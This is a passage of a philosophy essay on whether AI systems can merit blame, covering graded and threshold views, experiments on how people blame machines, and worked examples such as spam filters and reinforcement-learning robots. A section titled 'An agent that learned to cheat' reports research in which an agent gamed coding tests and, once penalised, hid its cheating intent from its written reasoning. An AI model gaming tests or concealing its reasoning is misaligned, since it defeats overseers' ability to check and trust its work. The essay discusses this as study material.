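The product and minimum rules are graded, even though they give zero to a filter that has plenty of one capacity but lacks others. A critic may say that any rule giving this filter zero contains a hidden threshold, but a threshold view sets a cutoff above zero, and these rules require only some amount of every capacity, however small. A threshold view that requires 0.4 of each capacity gives zero both to this filter and to one with a slight amount of the capacities it lacks. The product and minimum rules give the second filter a little fitness for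 blame, and more as its weak capacities improve.

The critic would be right if one of the capacities could not exist in tiny amounts. Perhaps an internal state either stands for a requirement or doesn't, and even the crudest norm representation would score 0.3. A system that acquired its first norm representation might then jump from no fitness for blame to an appreciable amount. The jump would come from the nature of the capacity rather than the arithmetic, but a graded view with such a jump would in effect be a threshold view.

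If blameworthiness has no such threshold, a filter that has the relevant capacities to a very small degree merits a trace of blame. Even the mildest reproach would be more than the filter merits, so this conclusion doesn't license reproaching it and is less absurd than it sounds. A grain of rice likewise has some weight, but too little to register on a kitchen scale, and cooks can ignore it.

Philosophers discussing free will already treat a very small degree of responsibility as almost none. In *How Blame Functions*, Wang (2022) objects that one kind of theory cannot explain why determinism would not leave everyone responsible "to an extremely small degree". This is an objection only because such a small degree would be almost as bad as none for anyone who wants to defend ordinary blame.

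A better objection is that traces of blame add up. Suppose the filter misplaces 10,000 messages a year, and each error merits 0.00225 of the blame that an adult would merit for the same carelessness. The year's total then equals the blame for 22.5 careless acts by an adult, which is enough to justify real resentment. A defender of a graded view can reply that fitness limits how strongly anyone may blame the filter, however often it errs. A three-year-old who carelessly spills her milk every morning for a year does not end up meriting an adult's share of blame. This seems right, but it means that fitness must limit the total blame as well as set the amount for each offence.

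With that ceiling, a trace of blame is harmless for a system that really has a little of each relevant capacity. Resenting a thermostat even faintly would still be absurd, because it has nothing for the resentment to be about.

### Heru and Henry

Graded views face a different difficulty if responsibility depends on reactive attitudes such as resentment. On a response-dependent theory, people are responsible because these attitudes towards them are appropriate. A response-independent theory reverses this explanation. Wang argues that response-dependent theories cannot account for degrees of responsibility.

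1. The reactive attitudes vary coarsely.
2. Responsibility varies finely.
3. Both claims are true by the same standard of coarseness.
4. So facts about the reactive attitudes cannot fully determine the facts about responsibility.

In Wang's example, Heru and Henry both have a mental impairment, and they steal the same woman's passport at different times. Heru would have acted on the moral reasons against such thefts in 40 per cent of the relevant possible situations, and Henry in 41 per cent. Henry seems slightly more responsible, but the woman is unlikely to resent him any more than Heru. She may believe that he is slightly more responsible, but a response-dependent theorist cannot appeal to that belief. Their theory explains responsibility by attitudes such as resentment, so it would be circular to explain those attitudes by judgements about responsibility.

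Wang supports premise 1 by comparing resentment with happiness. A teacher who wins a $50 prize may be happier than one who wins $5, but winning $57 does not make anyone happier than winning $56. Psychologists often measure emotions on scales with only a few steps, and even people who are good at describing their feelings use broad terms such as "terrible sadness". Wang accepts that this evidence is indirect, since people might feel differences they have no words for.

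A response-dependent theorist might answer that appropriate resentment could be more finely graded than anyone's actual resentment. Wang doubts this, because such theorists explain appropriateness by how people are disposed to respond in good conditions, such as when they know all the facts and make no errors. Knowing more about Heru and Henry would improve the woman's judgement of them, but it would not make her emotions more finely graded.

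The challenge does not affect graded views that base fitness on capacities, and premise 2 supports them. But if Wang is right about emotions, their coarseness would turn a response-dependent graded view into a threshold view with several further steps above the threshold. Suppose resentment came in five strengths, and the weakest was appropriate only towards agents with a capacity of at least 0.2. Fitness for blame would then rise in steps, and an agent with a capacity of 0.05 would merit no blame.

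### Half-suspended resentment

Defenders of response-dependence have answered that the reactive attitudes are more finely graded than Wang allows. They start from two of Strawson's examples: the psychoanalyst, whose ordinary moral attitudes towards a patient undergo a "half-suspension", and the parents of a small child, who he thought must strike a compromise. Many mixtures lie between full resentment and complete detachment, and a parent can move through them gradually as the child grows.

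This reply makes response-dependence a thesis about degrees, on which someone is blameworthy for a wrong to degree *D* if and only if, and because, she is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes to degree *D*. The philosopher Daniel Coren, who also reads Strawson in terms of degrees, says that children gradually become appropriate objects of these attitudes.

Research on fear gives the reply some support. Dominic Evans and colleagues found in 2019 that tendencies to act in fear closely followed factors such as a threat's size and speed and the distance to safety. The philosopher Laura Silva uses this work to argue that emotions vary finely because their components do. These components include attention, bodily feeling and the urge to act. If three components could each take ten levels, an emotion would have a thousand possible states. A coarse label such as "angry" would then be poor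 evidence that the feeling is coarse.

This reply weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. The woman's resentment may vary finely, but it would also have to vary with Henry's extra one per cent, and not with how well she slept. The example of parents does not settle the matter, because a mother who treats her daughter differently at seven than at six is responding to a whole year's growth. The reply shows at most that fine differences in resentment sometimes match fine differences in an agent, whereas the degree thesis requires appropriate resentment to match them every time.

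Half-suspension could in principle extend to machines, since it is not limited to people who are still growing up. A psychoanalyst's patient may be an adult, and Strawson thought that reactive attitudes vary in range and intensity as widely as relationships do. If a machine only ever had some of the relevant capacities, half-suspended resentment might be appropriate towards it for as long as it ran.

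But there has to be something to suspend, and resentment is a response to ill will or indifference. A five-year-old who hides her brother's shoes has some attitude towards him, but a spam filter that hides a wedding invitation has none towards the guest. The guest may be annoyed, but the appropriate degree of resentment is zero. The reply therefore applies only to machines that can show people some regard or disregard, and it does not show how to find out which machines can.

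### Experiments on blaming machines

Psychologists have studied whether people blame machines more when they see more capacity in them. In an experiment by Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014), 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents who broke rules in seven ways of varying seriousness. The agents were a normal human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot (Brown University, 2014). The volunteers blamed the normal human and the cyborg most, and the robot and the human without control least.

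A second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, compared agents that differed in whether they had a soul and whether they could choose. *Free will without metaphysics*, Monroe's summary in In-Mind, reports that the ability to choose that volunteers ascribed to an agent predicted 52 per cent of the variation in blame, while having a soul predicted none.

Accounts of these experiments differ on how much blame the robot received. According to Brown University, the robot in the second experiment bore no blame "by any criteria". Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, describe the advanced robot's blame as close to the midpoint of the scale, which is far from no blame. Either way, comparing five such different agents cannot show whether blame rises smoothly, because no intermediate agents were tested.

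Ladak and colleagues covered more of the range by asking 975 people in the United States about 26 entities. Each person rated half of them on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured moral agency by averaging the answers to two questions, how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

| Entity | Moral agency, out of 100 |
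|---|---|
| Plate | 9 |
| Roomba robot vacuum cleaner | 23 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 55 |
| Adult human | 94 |

ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee. Participants generally gave higher scores to the AI systems they thought were better able to plan or feel, but the match was loose. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral agency. The Tesla's high score may partly reflect how badly a car can hurt someone.

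The gradual rise in these average scores could hide a jump in individual participants' judgments. The Roomba would average 23 if every participant gave it 23, but also if 23 in every hundred gave it 100 and the rest gave it 0. In the second case, every participant would draw a sharp line, and they would disagree only about where it belongs. The plate's score is also a reason not to read much into low numbers. Presumably few people think a plate is slightly responsible for what it does, so its 9 probably comes from careless answers or confusion about the question.

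Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested for a progressive effect in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. About 160 British and American participants read one of three stories in which a powerful AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, a user orders the hacking. In the second, he asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI decides on its own to seek money and to get it by hacking. The figures are average blame out of 100.

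| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI jumped once it chose the crime, then levelled off. However, the AI was equally powerful in every story and differed in how much it decided for itself. Acting on orders is more like an excuse than an exemption, so the jump concerns blame for one act more than whether the AI is fit to be blamed at all. Three stories are also too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise.

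A further experiment by Carro and Lagnado bears more directly on capacity because it reversed the roles. A man who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received a blame score of 87, and one who chose the hacking himself received 94. Acting on orders reduced blame by about 7 points for a human and 26 for an AI. Participants may have thought the AI was less able to refuse, which is how Carro and Lagnado explain similar differences.

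Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, measured perceived capacity directly. In her first study, 180 people read about moral failures modelled on real ones, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only about 8 per cent on average, against 40 for the programmer and 35 for the company. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with almost 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI. However, Joo fitted a straight line to the answers, which could slope upward even if responsibility jumped at a threshold.

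Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people saw in an AI. Some participants read about a vaccine-allocation program called Tay, described as a tall thirty-year-old who enjoys hiking, likes coffee and has a dog. Others read about the same program without these details. Joo concluded from her experiments that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. If so, people can blame a machine more without any change in its capacities, since these details do not help a program to recognise moral reasons.

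Other experiments give some hint of a boundary. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes one in which people played a game for money against a human, a robot or a computer. The more they thought the robot could feel, the more responsibility they gave it for an unexpectedly small payout. The researchers found no such relation for the computer. People may regard an ordinary computer as the wrong kind of thing to hold responsible, but failing to find a relation is weak evidence for that.

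Findings conflict on whether people hold more autonomous systems more responsible. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites evidence that people hold more autonomous robots more responsible, but also a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners with less perceived agency. Findings on whether people blame machines more than humans also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

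People can also call a machine responsible without regarding it as a fit target of blame. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a driving study in which participants held AI assistants partly responsible for successes and failures, but not a navigation instrument without AI. They still saw the assistants primarily as tools, and *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) adds that they did not see them as agents deserving of moral accountability. By "partly responsible", participants may have meant little more than that the assistants were part of the cause, as a hurricane can be part of the cause of damage.

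If fitness for blame depends on what a machine can do, experiments like these are evidence only of what people believe about it. They matter more on a response-dependent theory, but only the responses of people in good conditions count, and many participants know little about how the machines work. Such knowledge may affect their responses. Factory workers in one study thought a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul" was waiting patiently than when they read that a numbered machine was idle, but a study of technology students did not find this effect. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* raises the possibility that experience with AI makes people less susceptible to such wording.

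A better test of whether people blame by degrees would describe the same harmful act by ten machines, each slightly better than the last at recognising moral reasons. Every participant would rate how much they blame each machine, or answer that it is not the sort of thing anyone can blame. If most people's ratings stayed at zero for several machines and then rose, they would be blaming as a threshold view recommends, even if each person's ratings began to rise at a different machine and the average therefore rose gradually.

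## How the views sort spam filters and reinforcement-learning agents

The spam filter's scores for norm representation and reason sensitivity have been assumptions so far. Tracing how a single correction changes a filter gives better estimates.

### Correcting a spam filter

A simple learning filter gives each word on a list a weight, which is positive if the word tends to appear in junk and negative if it tends to appear in genuine mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total, *s*, into a probability that the message is junk, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose it blocks anything with a probability above 0.9, and a wedding invitation arrives that mentions free drinks and asks guests to click a link to reply.

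1. The filter knows four words in the invitation. Their weights add up to 2.60, which gives a probability of 0.93, so it blocks the message.
2. The user finds the invitation in the junk folder and moves it to the inbox. The software records that the right answer was 0, for "not junk".
3. The error is 0 − 0.93, or −0.93. The software multiplies this by a learning rate of 0.2, which gives about −0.19, and adds the result to the weight of each of the four words.
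4. The weights now add up to 1.84 and the probability is 0.86, so a second copy of the invitation would get through.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| "click" | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| "invited" | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| "wedding" | −0.40 | −0.59 |
| Total | 2.60 | 1.84 |
| Probability of junk | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The correction also affects other mail. Suppose a scam contains the words "free", "click" and "account", and "account" has a weight of −0.20. Before the correction, the scam's total was 2.50, a probability of 0.92, so the filter blocked it. Now the total is 2.12 and the probability 0.89, so the scam gets through. A secretary who had thrown away a wedding invitation would know what her mistake was, so she would not become more trusting of strangers offering free phones. The filter only records which words go with which clicks, and has no state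 that represents a wedding, a guest or the disappointment of missing a wedding.

A spam filter's weights don't represent a requirement about where a message ought to go, even if the user's click indicates one. The filter changes in the same way if a cat walks across the keyboard and moves the message. If a user moves fifty scams into the inbox as a joke, the filter learns to deliver scams, and nothing in it represents this as a mistake. Many newer filters use neural networks with millions of weights, which can pick up on phrasing as well as single words. This makes them more accurate, but they still learn from a click by reducing the gap between their prediction and that click.

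The simple filter therefore scores zero for both norm representation and reason sensitivity. All the threshold views described so far exempt it from blame, as does any graded view that doesn't count flexibility by itself, so the filter gives no reason to prefer one kind of view to the other.

### A threshold on conduct

In *Webbot*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) call a mail-filtering program evil if it blocks messages it should pass or passes messages it should block. They measure the evil by counting these errors, so a program that blocks two genuine messages and passes three junk ones scores five. They also give a finer ordering, in which one set of errors is worse than another only if it includes all of the other's errors and at least one more. On that ordering, a filter that blocks one wedding invitation is neither better nor worse than one that delivers forty scams.

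Five years later, Floridi and Sanders developed this into a general account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it responds to its environment, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They define morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For a filter, the threshold might be that no more than one message in a hundred goes to the wrong folder.

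This threshold applies to conduct, and a system can meet it without having the capacity to merit blame, as a filter that misfiles one message in a thousand does. A swindler has that capacity but fails the standard of conduct. If a company relaxes its limit from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, an evil filter can become a good one without understanding anything new. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility and allow moral agents that have no mental states. On their view, an evil filter needs repair, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may resent it.

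Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also counts some robots as moral agents without requiring them to be persons, but he asks what explains their conduct. The robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must be impossible to explain without ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and must show that it understands its responsibility to another moral agent. The spam filter clearly fails the condition about intention, because four weights and a threshold completely explain why it blocked the invitation.

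### Learning from rewards

A spam filter gets the right answer after each mistake, but a reinforcement-learning agent gets only a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The agent has to learn by trial and error which actions bring more reward.

In the early 1960s, the computer scientist Donald Michie built one of the first reinforcement-learning agents, Menace, from about 300 matchboxes. It learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position Menace might face and held coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. The operator picked a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. If Menace lost, the operator removed the beads for the moves it had made. After a draw, the operator added one bead for each move, and after a win, three. After enough games, Menace rarely lost. Removing beads was a penalty that improved its later play,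 but it would be odd to say that Michie was blaming it.

Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer takes into account. Someone who watches Menace play a long series of games sees it change how it chooses moves, while someone who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for drawing and replacing beads. A 2008 reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguishes the user's view from the designer's. It argues that if nothing can modify the table of rules controlling an artificial agent, the agent is not a moral agent from the designer's view, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

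Michie's machine, Menace, can modify its table, so this argument does not exclude it. But fitness for blame shouldn't depend on the observer's view. A player who has never seen inside the boxes may believe that Menace is being spiteful, and she is wrong even if she never opens one.

Programs store numbers instead of beads. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it after acting:

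new value = old value + *α* × (*r* + *γv* − old value)

Here *r* is the reward, and *v* is the value of the best action available in the next situation. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *α* controls how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction where it can take a short route across a footpath, with a value of 8, or a long route, with a value of 6. The short route normally earns a reward of 3.5, *v* is 5, *γ* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5. One day, the robot hits a worker on the short route and receives a reward of −10. The short route's new value is 8 + 0.5 × (−10 + 4.5 − 8), or 1.25, so the robot now ranks the long route higher.

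The penalty has made the footpath safer, but it has not given the robot the worker's reason for wanting it safe. If an engineer switches the penalty off, the robot still tries the short route occasionally, and over two trips the route's value rises from 1.25 to 4.63 and then to 6.31. The robot then goes back to using the footpath, even if it hit somebody on both trips. In this respect it is like the driver who stayed out of the disabled parking bay only because of the fine.

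### When a penalty is blame

When a robot injures a worker, it receives the same reward of −10 and makes the same update whether a bump sensor sends the number automatically or the worker sends it by pressing a button in fury. Nobody is blaming the robot in the first case, but the worker may well be blaming it in the second. He is angry at what he takes to be carelessness, but the number would be the same if he were angry about a scratch on the floor.

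For the robot to receive the numerical penalty as blame, it would need to connect the penalty with having wronged someone. One way to test this is to let it avoid the penalty either by no longer hitting people or by blocking the signal from the worker's button. If it chooses between them only by which takes less effort, it treats the penalty only as something to avoid.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, also require more than a penalty. They argue that blame can modify a system's behaviour only if the system can recognise blame as such and process it in a way that leads to change. They suggest that a system could register complaints and alert a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if the complaints were justified, or that it could train on many examples of blame and then learn from new ones by itself. They see no obstacle in principle, and even think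 that machines might respond better than people, because weakness of will wouldn't stop a machine from acting on what it had learned and a well-programmed machine wouldn't start blaming its accusers.

In the version with a supervisor, the supervisor understands the complaint, rather than the system. The other version depends on what recognising blame involves. A program might classify "How could you?" as blame of strength 7 and pass −7 to its update rule. It would then recognise that someone was blaming it but not what for, so it would be no better a candidate for blame than the filter with a complaints box. The optimism about weakness of will also needs qualifying, because the robot has learned about only one junction, and the short route may still have a value of 8 at the next.

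Altehenger and Menges give reasons for blaming a machine besides changing its behaviour. They imagine a self-driving car that prioritises its customers' speed over pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can protest against its priorities, show each other that they care about pedestrians, and start a conversation about what cars should do, even if the car understands none of this. People condemn dead slaveholders for similar reasons. Altehenger and Menges conclude that there is some reason to extend blame to such machines, though other reasons may outweigh it. They treat whether a machine can be blameworthy as a separate question.

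Altehenger and Menges limit the proposal to systems with minimal intentional agency. Following the philosopher Christian List, they require that a system have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. The warehouse robot plausibly qualifies, since it represents where it is, assigns some outcomes a higher value than others, and chooses its route accordingly. The spam filter represents how likely a message is to be junk, but it is doubtful that it would like anything. Toddlers and many animals also meet the conditions, and Altehenger and Menges think it is an open question whether they can be blameworthy. Minimal intentional agency is therefore at most a first requirement for being a fit target of blame.

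A forward-looking account might require less of a system. *Find the Gap* considers whether social feedback could help people build better autonomous systems, even if those systems still lack many of the capacities that responsible agents seem to need. Such feedback could be valuable, as it is for the filter. But when a company redesigns its robot after receiving many angry letters, blame improves the company in a way that it doesn't improve the robot.

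### The taxi that wants only profit

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) makes the best case for blaming reinforcement-learning agents. It starts with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time, and his passengers are deep in conversation and nobody would find out, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has learned the same things while pursuing the same goal. It detects the man, makes the same calculation and also runs him over. If indifference to morality is enough to make Travis blameworthy, we need some difference between the two to excuse Tesber.

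Blame here means a negative moral evaluation of the agent together with disapproval of what it did. To blame Tesber is to judge it ruthless and disapprove of its ruthlessness. This blame involves no resentment, indignation or anger, and it does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment.

Their argument can be set out in five steps.

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
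2. Systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains why it runs the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Premise 1 comes from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who understand good will as a matter of what an agent wants. Premise 2 brings in reinforcement learning. Arpaly and Schroeder also accept the reward theory of desire, according to which wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that is more likely to release a positive learning signal when it represents that thing. In an example from Altehenger and colleagues, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Her smile triggers a signal that strengthens the link between seeing that step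 and making his own. On the reward theory, this effect of smiles on Louis's learning makes it true that he wants people to smile at him.

In the robot's update rule, the amount in brackets serves as the learning signal, which is positive when things turn out better than the robot estimated. If representing a profit produces a positive signal in Tesber, then Tesber wants profit, even if it feels nothing. Altehenger and colleagues add that Tesber also has desires on the standard functionalist theory, according to which a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about the thing desired. Tesber is less likely to have desires if they are dispositions to feel pleasure, although Altehenger and colleagues think it is an open question whether machines can have feelings.

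On the reward theory, if an engineer adds a penalty for running people over, and the taxi can represent that it has run someone over, the penalty helps give the taxi a desire not to. Adding the penalty may therefore give the taxi some good will, though it is not a way of blaming the taxi. If the taxi's sensors cannot distinguish a person from a crate, the taxi acquires only a desire to avoid bumps.

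Premise 4 requires an account of how something missing can explain an event. Altehenger and colleagues borrow an example from Arpaly and Schroeder. Crops may fail because the rains did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to everything on Earth, even though the crops would have survived if they had. The difference is that it rains in some nearby possible worlds. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and then it would have stopped.

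They use the same condition to answer the objection that dogs and toddlers also lack moral desires and so would be blameworthy. They argue that biology prevents a dog or a toddler from acquiring a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people, so there is no nearby world in which it has one. They add that if they are wrong, the result would not be very troubling, because the blame in question is so mild.

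The condition gives an odd result for machines. A second taxi might run the same software as Tesber on a cheaper computer that has no room for another goal. It would run the man over after the same calculation, but it would not be blameworthy, because there is no nearby world in which it has a desire to avoid killing people. How blameworthy a taxi is would then depend on how easily its designers could have made it different. Blame would again rest on correctability, which was the wrong kind of ground for blaming the lazy schoolboy and seems no better here.

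The story also leaves open how much Tesber understands. In one version, it represents the man only as a soft object, 40 centimetres high, that will not damage the car. In another, it represents that he is a person, that he will die, and that people would object to this, but gives none of this any weight. Being indifferent to something requires some grasp of what it is, so a hurricane isn't indifferent to the people in its path, even though it has no desire to spare them. Only the second Tesber looks ruthless, like the psychopath in Talbert's account, who understands that his victim objects and does not care.

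Even the second Tesber may not be a fit target of the kind of blame that people give up when they forgive. A woman who forgives her brother for a cruel remark stops resenting him, but she may still think the remark was cruel. The evaluation that Altehenger and colleagues defend can survive forgiveness in the same way. They can fairly reply that some philosophers take blame to be only a judgement of ill will. But a defender of a strict threshold could accept their argument, agree that Tesber is ruthless, and still hold that it is a mistake to resent Tesber.

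Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because designers give robots their goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. This answer is convincing for evaluations of character, since a description of someone's character can be accurate whatever caused that character. It would be less convincing for resentment, as the case of the little boy who woke up with a rascal's values shows.

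### Machines that keep the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that ordinary practices of praise and blame require much less of people than philosophers suppose.

1. A morally responsible agent is one with the capacities that people's practices of praise and blame reflect and develop.
2. People usually cannot observe each other's reasons, so they praise and blame on the basis of behaviour.
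3. Blame works by attaching something unpleasant to wrongdoing, and this gives the wrongdoer a reason that is not a moral one.
4. So these practices reflect and develop only the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms.
5. A robot with that capacity is therefore a morally responsible agent.

In Gogoshin's example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment may lead the man to apologise and to keep his promises in future. But the resentment didn't make it wrong to break this promise, and he presumably already knew it was wrong. The resentment gives him a prudential reason, which is to avoid its sting. Gogoshin compares this to programming, and thinks that people who respond directly to moral reasons probably learned to do so from something other than praise and blame.

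Gogoshin regards moral agency as a spectrum. Autonomy, which involves acting for moral reasons, is at the top, but responsibility begins lower down, where an agent can reliably comply. This threshold is a capacity defined by conduct, so it is close to the one Floridi and Sanders propose. A robot can meet Gogoshin's threshold without feeling disapproval, because designers can secure compliance in other ways.

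The problem is premise 2. People cannot see each other's reasons, but they can learn a good deal about them by watching how people act when circumstances change. Friends notice who is kind only in company, and they blame accordingly. So step 4 doesn't follow, because at least some of our practices respond to why people act.

Gogoshin's account classifies Tesber differently from that of Altehenger and colleagues. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms, despite being treated as responsible, lack the capacity to comply. If the same is true of machines, a taxi that breaks the rules whenever nobody is looking is not responsible, while one that never breaks them is. The machines that meet the threshold are therefore the ones that give people little to complain about. Gogoshin also allows that actively blaming a responsible robot may never be appropriate.

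Gogoshin's later work is more cautious. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the sense of deserving blame for what they did, apart from any good the blame would do. It also assumes that they cannot be responsible if responsibility consists in attracting attitudes such as blame in response to wrong actions or bad will. The paper questions whether these practices are worth protecting.

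### An agent that learned to cheat

An agent can earn rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a language-model agent to write programs by rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. The agent learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the training system counted as a pass. It also learned to trigger an error that caused the system to skip tests.

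Suppose a simple agent can either program honestly, which succeeds three times in ten and has a value of 0.3, or quit early, which it has never tried and which has a value of 0. Quitting early always earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards to count, the update rule raises the value of quitting early to 0.5 after one try and 0.75 after two. These values don't distinguish solving the problem from cheating. If reward were praise, the engineers would have been praising the agent for behavior they wanted to stop.

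The agent wrote out its reasoning before acting, and it often stated that it was going to get round the tests. Baker and colleagues tried penalising it for writing such thoughts. After enough training with this penalty, it still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to.

This result makes it harder to argue that a penalty can serve the function of blame. A programmer who sincerely accepted a colleague's criticism would stop cheating and have no reason to hide her plans. The result also shows a risk in any threshold based on reliable compliance, because testers who looked only at test results and written plans might have concluded that the agent kept the rules. Gogoshin's threshold therefore has to concern what an agent does when nobody can catch it, which is where Tesber fails.

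On the reward theory, the agent wanted passes, and its lack of a desire to do honest work helps explain the cheating, so Altehenger and colleagues could call it dishonest. But fixing the bug would have ended this form of cheating without giving the agent any new desire, and nobody would think the fix made it more honest. The simple agent with two values is not dishonest, because dishonesty requires some idea of what other people believe. Baker's agent is harder to judge, because it could describe the cheating as a way around the tests.

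### Learning reasons from correction

Other researchers are trying to build agents that learn from correction in a way closer to learning from blame. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Kevin Baum and colleagues propose adding a second component to a reinforcement-learning agent. It stores rules that link facts to duties, and ranks the rules for cases where duties conflict. Before the agent acts, this component determines which duties apply and excludes any action that would violate them. Ordinary reinforcement learning then chooses among the remaining actions. A "moral judge", who may be a person, corrects the agent by stating what it should have done and which fact was the reason to do it.

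Suppose a delivery robot's only rule is that a promised delivery time is a reason to arrive on time. While crossing a bridge, it passes a drowning man.

1. The judge tells the robot that it should have helped, because someone was drowning.
2. The robot adds a rule that a drowning person is a reason to help.
3. It ranks this rule above the rule about deliveries, since the two conflicted and the judge sided with helping.
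4. The next day, it sees a woman drowning off a pier and goes to help her, although this makes it late.

The warehouse robot learned that one route was worth 1.25, whereas the delivery robot has learned rules it can apply at a pier it has never visited. These rules distinguish what is required from what is rewarded, so helping stays required even if it earns no reward. The delivery robot therefore more plausibly represents norms than any of the earlier machines. Lisa Dargasz, one of Baum's co-authors, described a first implementation and some initial experiments in 2025.

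However, the robot accepts whatever reason the judge gives. If the judge had said that it should have stopped because the man was wearing a red hat, the robot would have added a rule about red hats and might now ignore a drowning woman with no hat. A young child may also accept a bad reason from an adult, but she has other concerns that can conflict with it, such as her distress at seeing someone struggle. The robot responds to what the judge calls a reason without being able to recognise whether it is one.

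On each view, the verdict for the warehouse robot is the same as for the spam filter. The views differ more over Tesber and the delivery robot. In the table, "fit target" means something that can fittingly receive whatever the view counts as blame or, for Gogoshin, a responsible agent.

| View | Capacity that changes the verdict | Is Tesber a fit target? | Is the delivery robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
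| Fischer and Ravizza | Recognising moral reasons in an understandable pattern | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Brink and Nelkin | Regularly recognising moral reasons and acting on them | No | Probably not |
| Macnamara | Sincerely acknowledging fault | No | No |
| Graded view | Some norm representation and some reason sensitivity | Not at all, or very slightly | Slightly |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Having desires, and being able to have had moral ones | Yes | Yes, if a missing desire explains what it did |
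| Gogoshin | Reliably complying with moral norms | No | Yes, if it is reliable enough |

The delivery robot might meet some of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions because it acts on every reason it has stored, and with enough corrections its rules might form a pattern that an outsider could understand. It would still fail their requirement that agents see themselves as apt targets of the reactive attitudes. Brink and Nelkin would probably exclude it because it can't judge whether a rule is a good one.

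On a graded view, the delivery robot deserves slight blame if learning rules from a judge counts as slight sensitivity to reasons, and none if it doesn't. Adding more rules would do little to settle this, but the ability to question a correction would matter more. Suppose the judge criticises the robot for passing a man in the water, and it replies that he was swimming well and waving to his children. If the robot could work that out for itself, and would have turned back had he been in trouble, it would be responding to the man's need for help and not only to the judge.

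## How the views sort frontier language models

A frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can often explain what is wrong with a bad moral rule that a user proposes, which the delivery robot could not do. But a robot is one machine in one place, and it is less obvious what anyone would be blaming if they blamed a language model.

### Weights, conversations and characters

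A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Each conversation runs the same weights on a different text, which contains what the user and the model have written so far. An agent is a conversation in which the model can also act, such as by running programs or sending emails. Developers also train the model to write as a particular character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a document of values called Claude's constitution, which Anthropic says "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". Someone who blames a model might therefore mean the weights, one conversation or the character.

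Suppose an agent tidying a woman's computer deletes a folder of photographs she had told it to keep. When she tells it off, it apologises and takes more care for the rest of the conversation, because her complaint is now part of the text it works from. The model's weights haven't changed, so the agent she starts the next morning is as careless as the first was. (Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but these only add to the text.) If the company later retrains the model to ask before deleting anything, new conversations will go better, but the conversation in which the agent deleted the photographs will already be over.

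| | Effect of correction in the conversation | Effect of retraining |
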